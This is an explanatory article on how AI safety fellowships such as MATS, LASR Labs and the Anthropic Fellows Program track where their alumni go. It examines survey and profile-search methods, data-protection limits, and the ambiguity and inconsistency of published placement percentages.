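# How AI safety research fellowships track where their alumni go

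## What are AI safety research fellowships, and why do they track their alumni?

An AI safety research fellowship is a selective program, lasting from a few weeks to several months, that trains or mentors people for work aimed at reducing serious harm from artificial intelligence. Participants (fellows, or "scholars" in some older documents) usually receive a stipend or at least pay nothing. Most programs are only a few years old, and they have multiplied quickly. Weronika Żurek, in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, puts the number of people finishing them in 2026 at 2,000 to 2,500, even though many accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants.

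Many programs publish figures on where their alumni work, such as AI companies, safety nonprofits, universities and government. A placement is the job, degree or funded research that an alumnus holds at a stated date after the program. A placement rate is the share of a stated group of alumni whose placements fall in a given category, such as "AI safety".

### The kinds of program

The best-known programs match fellows with experienced researchers, who mentor them as they try to produce a paper or similar work. The largest is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), which runs for 12 weeks in Berkeley and London with mentors from AI companies and nonprofits. For its summer 2026 cohort, MATS received about 2,200 applications and accepted about 120 fellows for roughly 100 mentors. LASR Labs, in London, puts fellows into small teams that each carry one project through to publication.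 ERA, in Cambridge, and Pivotal, in London, cover governance as well as technical research. The Astra Fellowship at Constellation, a research center in Berkeley, is longer and takes people who are moving into full-time safety work or want to found an organization.

Other programs teach skills. ARENA is an in-person technical bootcamp in London for engineers who want to move into alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. ML4Good runs shorter bootcamps. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) describes ARENA as the step that makes the research programs accessible. This complicates its alumni figures a little, since a graduate who goes on to MATS has done what the course is for but may not have a job at the time of the count.

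Policy fellowships prepare people for work on laws, institutions and government. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) runs summer fellowships in London and Washington, which for 2027 include a London track for people in communications, policy, operations and program management. Talos prepares people for AI policy careers in Europe. The Horizon Fellowship places people with technical expertise in US government offices and think tanks, so a fellow's government post is initially part of the program.

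Some AI companies also run fellowships. Anthropic, which trains the Claude models, launched its Fellows Program in 2024 as a pilot for 10 to 15 people. By late 2026, Anthropic counted more than 200 fellows since early 2025, all mentored by its staff. Larkin cites an acceptance rate of about 1.6 percent, based on more than 2,000 applications. The program has also widened beyond safety. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists tracks in machine learning systems, reinforcement learning and economic policy, as well as safety and security.

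Terms vary widely. The figures below for LASR Labs, ERA, ARENA and Astra are Larkin's, from November 2026. The MATS and Anthropic figures come from the organizations' own announcements, and Anthropic's date from early 2026.

| Program | Length | Pay and support |
|---|---|---|
| MATS (Winter 2027) | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks | £15,000, plus food, office space and travel support |
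| ERA | 10 weeks | Stipend, plus meals, transport, visas and research expenses |
| ARENA | 4–5 weeks | Travel, visa costs, accommodation and meals |
| Astra | 5 months | $8,400 a month |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | $3,850 a week in the US |

Technical fellows also get computing power for their experiments, worth up to $16,000 a month at MATS and about $15,000 at Anthropic. MATS raised its pay from $15,000 for its 12-week Summer 2026 program to $19,200 for the 12-week Winter 2027 program. It has also moved to three cohorts a year, starting with a ten-week program in autumn 2026. Cohorts elsewhere are much smaller, with LASR Labs and ARENA each taking a few dozen people at most.

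### Who pays

Anthropic pays for its own fellows. Most of the other programs depend on philanthropy, above all Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker known until recently as Open Philanthropy. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates that Coefficient Giving gave $409 million to AI safety in 2025, compared with $60 million from Longview Philanthropy, the next funder on the list. The bulletin's figure for 2026 is about $1 billion, though that seems to be Coefficient Giving's budget for all catastrophic risks, not only AI. Manifund warns that many of these numbers are best guesses. Manifund's *Announcing Trace* introduced a database that in August 2026 recorded $2.8 billion of AI safety funding going back to 2003, including some estimates.

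Funding for AI safety research fellowships comes largely from Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, which tries to increase the number of talented people working to prevent global catastrophes. Asya, a member of the team, says it gave away more than $150 million in 2025 and names MATS, Constellation, BlueDot Impact (which runs courses on AI safety) and the London Initiative for Safe AI (which houses LASR Labs) among its biggest grantees. The same budget also pays for university groups, career advice, conferences and media, so fellowships received only part of that total, and probably much less than $150 million.

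Individual grants give a better idea of what a program costs. Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) records a grant of $3,382,029 to MATS in June 2024, and Open Philanthropy later added $2,321,550 for research projects from the winter 2024–25 cohort. In 2025 it gave $2,344,072 to ERA for that year's AI fellowships and $1,647,005 to the London Initiative for Safe AI. GovAI received $2,995,207 in general support in February 2025, but it is also a research organization, so the grant does not show how much went to its fellows.

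### What the figures are for

Funders of training programs want to know whether the people they train end up doing the work. In 2020 and 2023, Coefficient Giving asked people who were already working on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had shaped their careers. Asya reports that 60 percent of the 329 respondents in 2023 named among their top four influences a program or organization that the Coefficient Giving team was funding. University groups came up most often, at 25 percent. Six people, or 2 percent, named MATS.

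The funder surveyed people already in the field about how they got there, whereas a placement rate is the share of all a program's alumni who went into the field. A small or young program could place every one of its alumni and still rarely come up in the survey, while a large one could come up often even if most of its alumni had left the field, because the survey didn't include people who had left.

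Funders also want to know what would have happened to the same person, or the same job, without the program, so a program that wants to persuade them has reason to publish more than a percentage. In its retrospective on the winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS reported what its 63 scholars thought they would otherwise have been doing. About 24 percent said independent alignment research without a mentor, and 21 percent said a job at a technology company outside alignment (they could pick several answers). Numbers like these appear in long reports and in grant applications, and outsiders usually can't read the applications.

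When recruiting, fellowships need a short answer for applicants who are choosing between programs, or between a fellowship and a job, and want to know whether the program leads anywhere. One high percentage on an application page provides that, but qualifications tend to get left out. When it advertised its Summer 2026 program on the Effective Altruism Forum, MATS wrote that "About 80% of alumni now work directly in AI safety/security". In a notice for the same program on an academic mailing list, MATS gave the same 80 percent but applied it only to alumni who had graduated before 2025. MATS most likely did one calculation and left the condition out of the forum post, but readers of that post would still have thought the figure included the most recent graduates.

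Recruiting also influences which career outcomes a fellowship gives figures for. Anthropic tells prospective fellows that over 35 percent of past fellows joined the company full-time to work on AI safety. It adds that it has supported "many more" who do safety work elsewhere, but gives no figure for them. This makes sense because applicants may well be hoping for a job at Anthropic, but it leaves out the figure a funder would most want, the total who stayed in safety work at any employer.

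The third use is improving the program, for which detailed breakdowns are useful. As part of redesigning how it selects fellows, MATS analyzed 123 responses to an alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025. When asked how MATS had helped, 32 respondents chose increased research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. MATS summarized the results as dominated by connections and résumés, with skills trailing, which fits these counts only if the networking and credential answers are added together. MATS calls the results evidence about the upper bound of its impact, because the people who answered were disproportionately engaged and successful.

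Alumni feedback also led MATS to cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour before the winter 2023–24 cohort. But alumni can only report what happened to them. In late 2025 MATS also interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the skills they found lacking. The resulting recommendations included standardized evaluations by mentors and practice on production code. None of this produces a headline percentage, and programs have little reason to publish it where applicants would see it.

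### The five parts of a placement figure

In autumn 2026, MATS stated on its application page that "75% of pre-2026 alumni are now working in AI alignment, transparency, and security". To interpret a placement statistic like this, a reader needs to know its numerator, denominator, date, category and data source. MATS supplies some of these.

MATS reports that 75 percent of its "pre-2026 alumni" hold a qualifying placement, but it does not give the number of people. It had trained 446 fellows by the time it advertised its Summer 2026 program, and 75 percent of 446 is about 335. If the percentage instead covers only the 123 people who answered the 2025 survey, the number is about 92. Either is possible because MATS does not explain whether the denominator includes alumni it could not trace.

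Leaving out the 2026 cohorts is defensible because people who finished a few months ago have had little time to find work, and many go straight into MATS's extension, a further 6 to 12 months of funded research that accepts over 80 percent of applicants. But *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, MATS's home page, gives the figure as "75% of alumni", again without the condition. The page counts 631 participants since late 2021, and 75 percent of them would be about 473 people, about 140 more than on the narrower reading.

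"Now" presumably means whenever MATS last checked, and the application page doesn't give that date. MATS evidently doesn't update its pages together, since the home page still lists a stipend of $1,250 a week while the application page has the higher Winter 2027 amount, so a placement figure could easily be older than the text around it. The figure also combines people who finished less than a year ago with people who finished more than four years ago. It includes someone who started safety research last week but excludes someone who did it for three years and then left. Anthropic's 35 percent covers fellows who "subsequently joined" the company, which would include any who have since quit, so unlike MATS's figure, it can't fall when people leave.

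The category, "AI alignment, transparency, and security", closely matches the program's own name and does not mention governance, though MATS trains people for that too. It is also unclear whether alumni are counted by their employer or by the work they do. MATS lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta AI among the organizations that have hired its alumni. These companies employ people to work on safety and also on capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful, so an engineer who trains larger models at one of them might or might not be in the 75 percent. It is equally unclear whether the figure includes alumni still paid by MATS, either through the extension or through the Residency, a newer program that pays researchers $155,000 to $285,000 a year for 6 to 24 months. They are clearly doing safety research, but no other employer has hired them yet.

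The last part is the source of the data, which MATS doesn't give on the application page. The figure could come from a survey, from staff looking up each alumnus online, or from both. A survey would tend to push the percentage up, because alumni who have left the field are probably less likely to answer one from their old fellowship. A search of public profiles would find at least some of them.

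## How do programs find out where alumni went, and how do they sort the jobs?

A program can ask its alumni what they are doing, look them up online, or hear about them from mentors and employers. Each method misses different people, so two careful programs with identical alumni could publish quite different percentages. They could also classify the same jobs differently, because many alumni hold positions that don't fit neatly into "safety" or "not safety".

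### Asking at the end

Programs can most easily ask fellows where they are going next in the last week, when everyone is still around. Nearly everyone answers, and the survey takes staff a day or two at most, but the answers are mostly plans. *Learning by Collaborating in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a university pilot, outside AI safety, in which faculty and student interns worked together on AI projects. It reports that 12 of the 15 fellows surveyed planned to continue their work into the summer or the next academic year. That is encouraging for a pilot, but someone would have to ask again later to learn how many did continue.

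Plans are especially unsettled at the end of a safety fellowship, because many fellows haven't started looking for work or don't need to yet. In MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort, 48 percent of scholars were partway through a degree, so many presumably had a course to go back to. Others stayed at MATS, which accepted 36 of the 50 scholars who applied for its spring 2024 extension. The winter cohort had only 63 people, so anyone counting jobs that spring would have found a large part of it still at MATS.

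The survey is still worth running, partly because it is the best chance to collect a personal email address (university addresses expire), a LinkedIn link, and permission to get in touch later.

### Asking later

A survey sent a year or more after the program can ask about actual jobs and collect details that no outsider could find. One respondent to MATS's 2024 alumni survey was a postdoctoral researcher working on other topics who still thought about alignment in their "spare time". Another had gone back to a PhD and was trying to turn an idea from MATS into a thesis project. Both would probably look like ordinary academics online.

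The main drawback of surveys is that many alumni don't respond. MATS heard from 72 alumni of its first four programs, or 46 percent. Staff can send reminders, but each one uses up some goodwill, and an alumnus of three programs may get three surveys. Long questionnaires also discourage responses. MATS asked alumni to describe their career plans but told them to spend less than five minutes on it.

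Small choices in how programs process the answers also affect the results. When MATS analyzed its 2025 alumni survey, it treated a blank as a "no", so someone who skipped the question about funding was counted as having received none. This lowers the results a little, while the bias toward successful alumni raises them. The analysis also left out people from early cohorts for which MATS had no application data, so it used only 106 of the 123 responses.

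### Looking people up

In a profile search, staff work from a list of alumni, check each person's LinkedIn page, personal website or entry on an employer's staff page, record their current position, and assign it to a category. Brown University Data Science Institute's *Career Outcomes* describes how staff for a master's program collect graduates' LinkedIn profiles and review all of them once a year, usually in August.

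This reaches people who would never answer a survey, and the time it takes is manageable. At ten minutes a person, covering MATS's 446 fellows would take about 74 hours, or roughly two weeks of one employee's time.

*USEQIP* (2026) describes an attempt to trace everyone who had attended an undergraduate summer school in quantum information science since 2009. In January 2026 the organizers found information on 320 of 387 alumni, or about 83 percent. They counted 77 people in the quantum workforce and 114 in related graduate study, which together make 49 percent of all alumni. They also report that 66 percent "continued in quantum-related fields", after leaving out people they couldn't find and people who were still undergraduates. Leaving out the undergraduates seems fair, since they hadn't had the chance to continue yet, but leaving out the missing alumni is riskier because it assumes they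 resemble the ones who were found.

The organizers also report that 75 percent of the traceable alumni who had finished their undergraduate degrees went on to related graduate study. This is higher than the 66 percent figure even though it covers only graduate study, probably because it includes people who studied quantum science for a while and then did something else.

AI tools can now do much of the reading. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay used them to extract data from over 600 profiles across nine fellowships, then judged by eye who was working in AI safety. However, he included only people who mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, who he estimates are a third to a half of all alumni. A program can avoid this problem by starting from its own list of names, but it then has to make sure that the tool has found the right person. Mistakes are most likely with common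 names. Checking a random sample by hand would give some idea of the error rate.

Other mistakes come from the profiles. People forget to update them or never make one, and some government staff may prefer to keep their work offline. Job titles can also be uninformative. One MATS alumnus wrote that they were about to join Anthropic as a "Member of Technical Staff" on a team studying "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to have a flaw so they can examine it. This is safety research, but a reader couldn't tell that from the title alone. The same person was pausing a PhD, so an out-of-date profile would have put them in a different category.

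A program can use a survey for detail and a search to fill the gaps. After the 2024 survey, MATS staff said they were researching where each alumnus had ended up, because the survey data was incomplete but the information was usually public.

### Hearing from mentors and employers

Programs also learn about alumni jobs without asking, such as when a mentor hires a former fellow, an employer asks for a reference, or someone announces a new job in the alumni chat. This takes no effort and is often the quickest way to hear about a move. It is also the most biased source, since mentors and safety employers hear mainly about people who stayed in their circle. An alumnus who went back to ordinary software work may not have told anybody.

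News of this kind is useful for alumni profiles. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* profiles a chosen group of former fellows, including one who pursued opportunities with the United Nations and the US government, became a research scholar at GovAI and now works on AI governance at Microsoft. Profiles can show how a career develops over several jobs, which a percentage can't. But ERA chose these fellows because they are actively working on reducing risks from AI, so their profiles don't show how common such careers are.

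The National Association of Colleges and Employers (NACE) publishes standards for how American colleges track what graduates do first after leaving. NACE's *Frequently Asked Questions* accepts informal reports from faculty, employers and social media, but recommends confirming them with the graduate. It also suggests contacting graduates repeatedly, for example monthly, instead of relying on one survey.

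Because the information comes from several sources, NACE replaces the response rate with a "knowledge rate", the share of the graduating class whose outcome the college knows. NACE's target is 65 percent. The formula in its *First-Destination Survey Standards and Protocols* counts graduates who are still looking for work as known, along with those who aren't looking. NACE asks colleges to publish the knowledge rate beside the share of graduates with a job or further study, and to explain how they collected the data.

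NACE's rule for updates would suit fellowships fairly well. It counts the latest known outcome within the collection period, even when that outcome is worse, so a graduate who reports a job in August and has lost it by November is recorded as looking for work. But someone who was looking for work at graduation and ignored every later email also stays in that category. A fellowship that followed this rule using surveys alone would leave many alumni permanently recorded as looking for work, when a quick search would show that some had found jobs.

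### Consent and personal data

Career histories are personal data, even when people have put them online. Programs in the UK, and programs elsewhere that recruit people in the UK or the EU, generally have to follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) or its British version. Under these laws, an organization needs a legal basis for using someone's data and, broadly, can use the data only for the purpose it collected them for.

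Fellowships' most useful records come from applications, but applicants submit their CVs, references and test answers so that staff can decide whether to admit them, not for studying their careers three years later. These records show what people were doing before the program. Without them, a program could count an alumnus as a successful placement when that person already had the same job when they applied.

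A program that wants to reuse old applications can ask the applicants for new consent. Many won't reply, especially those the program rejected, and those who do may not be typical. The usual alternative is to rely on "legitimate interests" as the legal basis, which means documenting why the program needs the data, whether it could manage with less, and whether the applicants' interests outweigh its own. The law is more lenient about research and statistics than about most new uses, but it still calls for safeguards, such as replacing names with codes and reporting only on groups.

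Asking for consent on the application form would solve most of this for future cohorts. The question should be optional, and the people choosing fellows shouldn't see the answer, because consent means little if applicants think refusing will hurt their chances.

MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reuses application records by joining them to a record of what alumni later published. Before running this and related analyses, MATS (2026) removed the columns containing personal details and gave each person an ID. Someone with access to the file that links IDs to names can still identify people, and data like this remain personal data under GDPR.

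Reporting only group results doesn't always protect people's privacy either. MATS's breakdown of its 2025 alumni survey includes a cohort with four respondents, all of whom had published something and received funding since the program. Anyone who knows who answered therefore knows this about each of them. These facts are flattering, but the same table could have shown that none of the four had found work. The usual remedy is to merge small cohorts or leave them out.

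GDPR covers information copied from public profiles, and an organization that collects it normally has to tell the people concerned, with some exceptions for research. LinkedIn's terms also prohibit automated scraping. Clay handles these restrictions by deciding on requests for the raw data one person at a time.

### Employer, topic and status

Once a program knows what its alumni do, the simplest way to sort them is by type of employer: company, nonprofit, university or government. Staff can usually do this from a profile in seconds, and two people doing it independently would rarely disagree. But the type of employer doesn't show whether someone works on AI safety, because AI companies also hire for capabilities work and universities employ many people who have nothing to do with AI.

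Sorting by topic gets closer to what funders want to know, but it takes much more judgment, because someone has to decide what counts as AI safety work and whether each person does it. When a reader asked Clay how he had defined working in AI safety, he replied that he had no formal definition and had been "eyeballing it a bit". NACE's standards for colleges exclude sorting graduates' jobs by whether they relate to the subject studied, because that "can be subject to interpretation". Fellowships can't really do the same, because their purpose is to get people into a particular field. But they could write down their definition before they start, and have two people sort the same alumni separately to see how often they disagree.

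The last option is to sort alumni by status, such as staff, student, independent researcher, participant in another fellowship, or unemployed. This gives an idea of how settled they are. A permanent researcher and someone living on a three-month grant may work on the same problem, but the permanent researcher is more likely to still be working on it next year.

Programs often mix these schemes within one question. In its 2024 survey, MATS offered "Working/interning on AI alignment/control", "Conducting alignment research independently" and "Working/interning on AI capabilities", among other answers. The first and third answers differ in topic, while the first and second differ in status. A PhD student writing a thesis on alignment could choose either of the first two. Because "working" and "interning" are combined, readers can't tell from the results how many people had a lasting job.

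Separate questions about employer, topic and status would take alumni perhaps a minute longer to answer. The program could then calculate any of the usual percentages from the answers, and readers could too if the program published the counts.

### The hard cases

Safety staff at frontier AI companies are hard to classify because they work on AI safety for companies that build the systems in question. MATS reported that alumni respondents on safety teams at these companies generally chose "alignment/control", but some also ticked "capabilities". People disagree about whether this work should count as a success for a safety fellowship, but a program can at least report these alumni on a separate line.

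**PhD students.** A PhD student's profile typically gives a department and perhaps a supervisor, which may not be enough to tell whether the thesis is about safety. Some students were already enrolled when they joined the fellowship, so it didn't place them in a PhD, though it may have changed their topic. It would make sense to count PhD students only if their topic is safety, and to record whether they began the degree before or after the program.

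The label "independent researcher" covers people with a year's grant and a clear project, and also people who are between jobs and prefer not to say so. One MATS respondent had been applying for safety positions "for years" and found short-term grants too stressful. Programs could separate most of these cases by asking alumni how they are funded and for how many more months, but not by searching their profiles.

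Founders of safety startups are hard to classify because they have no employer to check, and the company's own description may be the only evidence that it works on safety. One alumnus who told MATS they were working on capabilities described the job as "AI safety-boosting startups" at an incubator for defensive technology. A staff member might well have classified the same description as safety work. Founders can also be counted in two figures. When advertising its ninth program, MATS gave its 80 percent figure and then separately listed 10 percent who had co-founded active startups in the field. The 10 percent are probably included in the 80, but the wording doesn't make this clear.

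Of the profiles Clay collected, about 11 percent listed another fellowship after their first. These people are still in the field but haven't yet found a job in it. If both programs count them as alumni, each person will appear as two placements in field-wide totals.

Some alumni take field-building jobs, such as running fellowships, organizing courses or making grants. Several MATS respondents considered this kind of work, and one listed grantmaking and "helping with a program like MATS" as ways to reduce AI risk indirectly. A program that counts only research jobs leaves these alumni out. Including them seems reasonable, since they work on AI safety full-time, but a program could then raise its placement rate by hiring its own graduates. Listing those hires separately would solve this problem.

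Governance jobs at large technology companies, such as the ERA alumna's at Microsoft, are similarly hard to classify. "AI governance" can mean working on catastrophic risks or making sure a product complies with privacy law, and the job title may be the same for both.

### One cohort, several placement rates

An invented cohort of 20 people shows how much these choices matter. A year after the program, they are doing the following:

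| Position | People |
|---|---|
| Staff at safety nonprofits | 6 |
| Staff on company safety teams | 3 |
| Staff on a company's pretraining team | 1 |
| Staff at government AI institutes | 2 |
| PhD students working on safety | 2 |
| PhD student working on something else | 1 |
| Independent safety researchers | 2 |
| In another safety fellowship | 1 |
| Software engineer | 1 |
| Unknown | 1 |

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a model, so the person on that team does capabilities work.

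| Who counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Staff of nonprofits and government | 8 of 20 | 40% |
| Staff in safety jobs, leaving out the unknown person | 11 of 19 | 58% |
| Staff in safety jobs, leaving out the unknown person, students and the fellow | 11 of 15 | 73% |
| Anyone doing safety work, whatever their status | 16 of 20 | 80% |
| Anyone doing safety work, leaving out the unknown person | 16 of 19 | 84% |
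| Anyone with a job, studies or a fellowship, leaving out the unknown person | 19 of 19 | 100% |

All of these calculations are correct. Someone who distrusts AI companies and wants to know how many people have secure jobs elsewhere would choose 40 percent. The program's own website would more likely use 80 percent, which fairly describes how many people are still working on AI safety. The last row is close to how colleges count under NACE's rules, if the independent researchers qualify as freelancers. It isn't useful for judging a safety fellowship, because it counts the software engineer and the pretraining engineer the same as everyone else.

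The table assumes that the program knows exactly what 19 people are doing, but a profile search might not show this. Suppose that all four company employees have the title "Member of Technical Staff" and that all three PhD students list only a computer science department. If staff count all seven as doing safety work, the total is 18 of 20, or 90 percent. If they count only people whose profiles clearly mention safety, the total is 11 of 20, or 55 percent, made up of the nonprofit and government staff, the independent researchers and the fellow. The true figure under the same definition is 80 percent.

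A survey would give the program accurate answers from fewer people. If the four alumni outside safety (counting the unknown person as one of them) didn't reply, and four of the 16 doing safety work were too busy to reply, the other 12 would all report safety work. The program would then get a placement rate of 100 percent with a response rate of 60 percent.

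## What does MATS report about its alumni?

MATS published detailed survey results on its alumni's careers in 2024. Since then it has mostly published a single percentage, which has fallen from 80% to 75%. The group it describes has also changed.

The surveys go back to the summer 2023 program. MATS left career outcomes out of its retrospective on that program because a scholar's research and career are difficult to evaluate until 3 to 12 months afterward, and it started collecting them separately. MATS also found it plausible that the top one to five scholars produced most of the impact. If so, a placement rate misses a lot, because it counts the founder of a research organization the same as someone living on a short grant.

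### The 2024 survey

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed the roughly 157 alumni of its first four programs (winter 2021–22 to summer 2023), and 72 (46 percent) answered. The most recent alumni had finished less than a year earlier, and the first about two years earlier. The highest degree was a bachelor's for 40 percent of respondents, a master's for another 40 percent, and a PhD for the rest.

MATS reported that 49 percent of the alumni who answered were "Working/interning on AI alignment/control" and 29 percent were "Conducting alignment research independently". These groups had about 35 and 21 people, so more than a third of the combined 78 percent were independent researchers. The 56 people in both groups were 36 percent of all 157 alumni, and MATS didn't know what the alumni who hadn't answered were doing.

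It isn't clear what counts as "working." One respondent was on an interpretability project (studying what happens inside AI models) at AI Safety Camp, another training program, and had just finished an introductory fellowship elsewhere. A second was in the first year of graduate school at Oxford, continuing research begun at MATS, and a third was co-founding a for-profit safety company. MATS called these descriptions representative but didn't say which category each person had chosen. The two categories may also be too narrow, since one respondent wanted to continue working on AI policy in the US government. Most funders would count that as AI safety work, but it is neither alignment work nor independent research.

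MATS later corrected a much smaller figure in the report, the share of alumni working on capabilities, from 7 percent (five people) to 1.4 percent (one person). Two of the five hadn't completed the program before winter 2023–24, so they were outside the survey's scope. Two others were in scope but answered only in September 2024, after MATS had finalized the data for its charts. Including them would give 3 of 74, or 4.1 percent, but MATS argued that this would misrepresent the results because several other alumni had also answered late. That seems right, although adding all the late answers would have been better. MATS did keep the job descriptions of all three people in the text. One person is 1.4 percentage points in a survey of this size, so small decisions about whom to include can change a small category's share several-fold, though they matter much less for the 78 percent.

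MATS also wrote that 20 percent of respondents had reported some further outcome, such as founding an organization, but referred to them as "these 16 respondents". Sixteen of 72 is 22 percent. Sixteen is 20 percent of 80, so MATS may have used a slightly different group for that question.

Since MATS, 54 percent of respondents, or about 39 people, had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64 percent accepted an offer. That figure leaves out everyone who was rejected before or during the first round, so it isn't the chance that someone who leaves MATS will find a job. Even if all 39 gave details, only 25 accepted an offer, fewer than the 35 who said they were working or interning on alignment. Some of those 35 were presumably PhD students or founders, or already had their jobs before MATS.

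MATS also asked alumni what support they still needed, and 39 percent said they would benefit from job recommendations. That is a high share given that 78 percent were already doing safety work, probably because many were living on grants or in temporary positions.

As for research, 68 percent had published something on alignment during or since the program. The most common kind of publication, at 45 percent, was a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers share their work. Posts there can be serious research, but nobody has to accept them first, so the 68 percent is a weaker measure of quality than a count of conference papers would be. A separate 78 percent figure in the report is the share of respondents who thought their publication possibly or probably wouldn't have happened without MATS.

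### Five months after the extension

The next detailed figures concern 36 scholars who stayed on for MATS's four-month extension from April to July 2024. MATS asked them about their plans near the end and got 16 answers, mainly from people based in its London office. It then surveyed and interviewed scholars again about five months after the program, and 18 took part. MATS reported these outcomes as of early December 2024 (the numbers of people follow from the percentages):

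| Position | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Independent research | 33% | 6 |
| PhD | 22% | 4 |
| Technical safety organization | 6% | 1 |
| Building skills in industry, outside AI safety | 6% | 1 |
| No work found | 17% | 3 |

These add up to 15 people, which leaves three of the 18 unaccounted for. MATS also said 61 percent were working full-time on AI safety and 22 percent were doing some safety-related work. Sixty-one percent of 18 is 11 people, the sum of the first three rows, so MATS seems to have counted every independent researcher and PhD student as working full-time on safety. If so, only one of the 11 had a job at a safety organization.

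Elsewhere in the same retrospective, MATS reports that about 17 percent found work at "established orgs", which would be three people, not one. The higher figure may include people at organizations that don't do safety work, such as one who joined a frontier AI company in a technical role outside safety. MATS also describes the same follow-up as three months after the program in one place and five months in another. Scholars could start the extension late, so the real gap probably differed from person to person.

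The publication figure has a similar problem. MATS says in its summary that 75 percent of scholars published their results in some form, "of which 57% got accepted to a conference". Further down, it says that 57 percent of the whole cohort published a peer-reviewed paper. The first version would mean that about 15 scholars had papers accepted, and the second about 20.

The retrospective is more useful for judging whether plans come true, because MATS could compare what some scholars had intended with what they ended up doing. At the end of the extension, almost all of them hoped to join an existing safety organization, as either their first or second choice. Their median confidence in their plans was 6.5 out of 10. Two people entered or continued a PhD as planned, one co-founded an organization called Decode Research, and one clearly succeeded in joining a safety organization. MATS found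 no clear case of someone who had planned to join a frontier AI company and then did. It concluded that scholars getting exactly what they had listed was "relatively rare". This is good evidence against using exit surveys to measure placement, even though the sample is tiny.

MATS defined employment broadly, as any paid position in a company, university or program, and called the situation of the three people without work "a partial failure of our offboarding processes". It blamed a lack of backup plans, the difficulty of moving from supervised research into industry, gaps in technical skill or research experience, and a shortage of safety jobs. It planned to offer more career coaching and to identify scholars at risk earlier. MATS warned that the sample was small and that respondents might not be typical. An unemployment rate is still useful to applicants, but MATS hasn't given one alongside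 any of its later headline figures.

### The headline figure since 2025

By autumn 2025, MATS was advertising a figure for its alumni as a whole. In the call for its ninth program, which closed on October 2, MATS said that 80 percent of those who had graduated before 2025 were working on "AI safety/security". It then repeated the number for most of a year, sometimes without the date limit:

| When | Where | Share | Whose | Category |
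|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Call for the ninth program | 80% | Graduated before 2025 | "AI safety/security" |
| By January 2026 | Fundraising post | 80% | "Pre-2025 alumni" | "AI safety" |
| By January 2026 | Forum call for Summer 2026 | About 80% | "Alumni" | "Directly in AI safety/security" |
| June 2026 | Mailing-list call for Autumn 2026 | 80% | Graduated before 2025 | "Directly in AI safety/security" |
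| After June 7, 2026 | Home page | 80% | "Alumni" | "AI alignment, transparency, and security" |
| September 2026 | Home page | 75% | "Alumni" | "AI alignment, transparency, and security" |
| November 2026 | Application page | 75% | "Pre-2026 alumni" | "AI alignment, transparency, and security" |

Ryan Kidd wrote the fundraising post, answering on behalf of MATS, and Dhan (2026), a member of its operations staff, wrote the June call, *Apply by Jun. 7*. Both include the date limit. It is missing from MATS's Summer 2026 forum call and from its home page, then titled *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions that programs' placement rates can differ between their lists of accomplishments and their recruitment pages. It names no program and attributes the differences to organizations updating their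 evidence.

MATS also changed the wording of the category, but this probably had little effect. In June 2026 it was using the 80 percent figure with both "AI safety/security" and "AI alignment, transparency, and security", so its staff seem to treat the two phrases as equivalent. The category differs more from the one in the 2024 survey, where the 78 percent figure covered alignment, control and independent alignment research. "Safety/security" would presumably also include people working on governance and on protecting AI systems from theft. The 2024 figure also describes survey respondents, while the later one describes alumni, so the change from 78 to 80 percent does not show that outcomes improved.

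MATS does not appear to have recalculated the 80 percent figure between October 2025 and June 2026. Over those eight months it repeatedly updated its research statistics, with citations of fellows' papers going from 5,200 to 7,400 and then to 12,300, but the placement rate and the share of founders stayed the same. This is understandable, because finding out where several hundred people work takes much longer than counting citations. But readers who saw the word "now" in June 2026 were probably looking at a count from the previous year.

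The number dropped to 75 percent between June and early September 2026, when it appeared in MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. In late November, MATS still listed 75 percent on its application page, along with a total of 17,000 citations. Its home page already listed 19,000 citations in early September, so the application page's numbers are probably from the summer, and "now" there means about the middle of 2026.

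### Named employers and founders

In the call for its ninth program, MATS also said that the 80 percent included "200+" people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, RAND, Redwood Research, METR, Apollo Research "and more". Because of "and more", the 200 could be spread over any number of other employers, and may even be everyone in the 80 percent who has an employer. MATS doesn't give a number for any single organization, so the claim doesn't show how many alumni went to the three AI companies at the start of the list.

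If 200 people are part of the 80 percent, at least 250 alumni must have graduated before 2025. MATS had 446 alumni by the start of 2026, and 98 of them were in the summer 2025 program, so at most 348 had finished before 2025. The true number is lower, because the winter 2024–25 cohort also finished in 2025. On these figures, the 80 percent is between 200 and 280 people.

MATS's claim that 10 percent of alumni are founders would then mean about 25 to 35 people. MATS has described this group in different ways. In autumn 2025 it said they had "co-founded active AI safety/security start-ups", with examples including Apollo Research, Timaeus and Leap Labs. In the Summer 2026 forum call it said they had co-founded "AI safety startups", without specifying whether these were still active. Kidd's fundraising answer uses the phrase "orgs or teams", which could include someone who started a team inside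 an existing employer. The figure was 10 percent each time, so either these differences don't affect many people or MATS wasn't using the words precisely.

Definitions can affect how individual alumni are counted. Thomas Larsen attended two MATS programs, worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and left to found the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. He is now a researcher at the AI Futures Project. He is a founder, but whether he has co-founded an "active" start-up depends on whether the center is still operating and whether an advocacy group counts as a start-up. Another alumnus co-founded PRISM Eval, which tests AI models for weaknesses, and has since moved on to found a different company.

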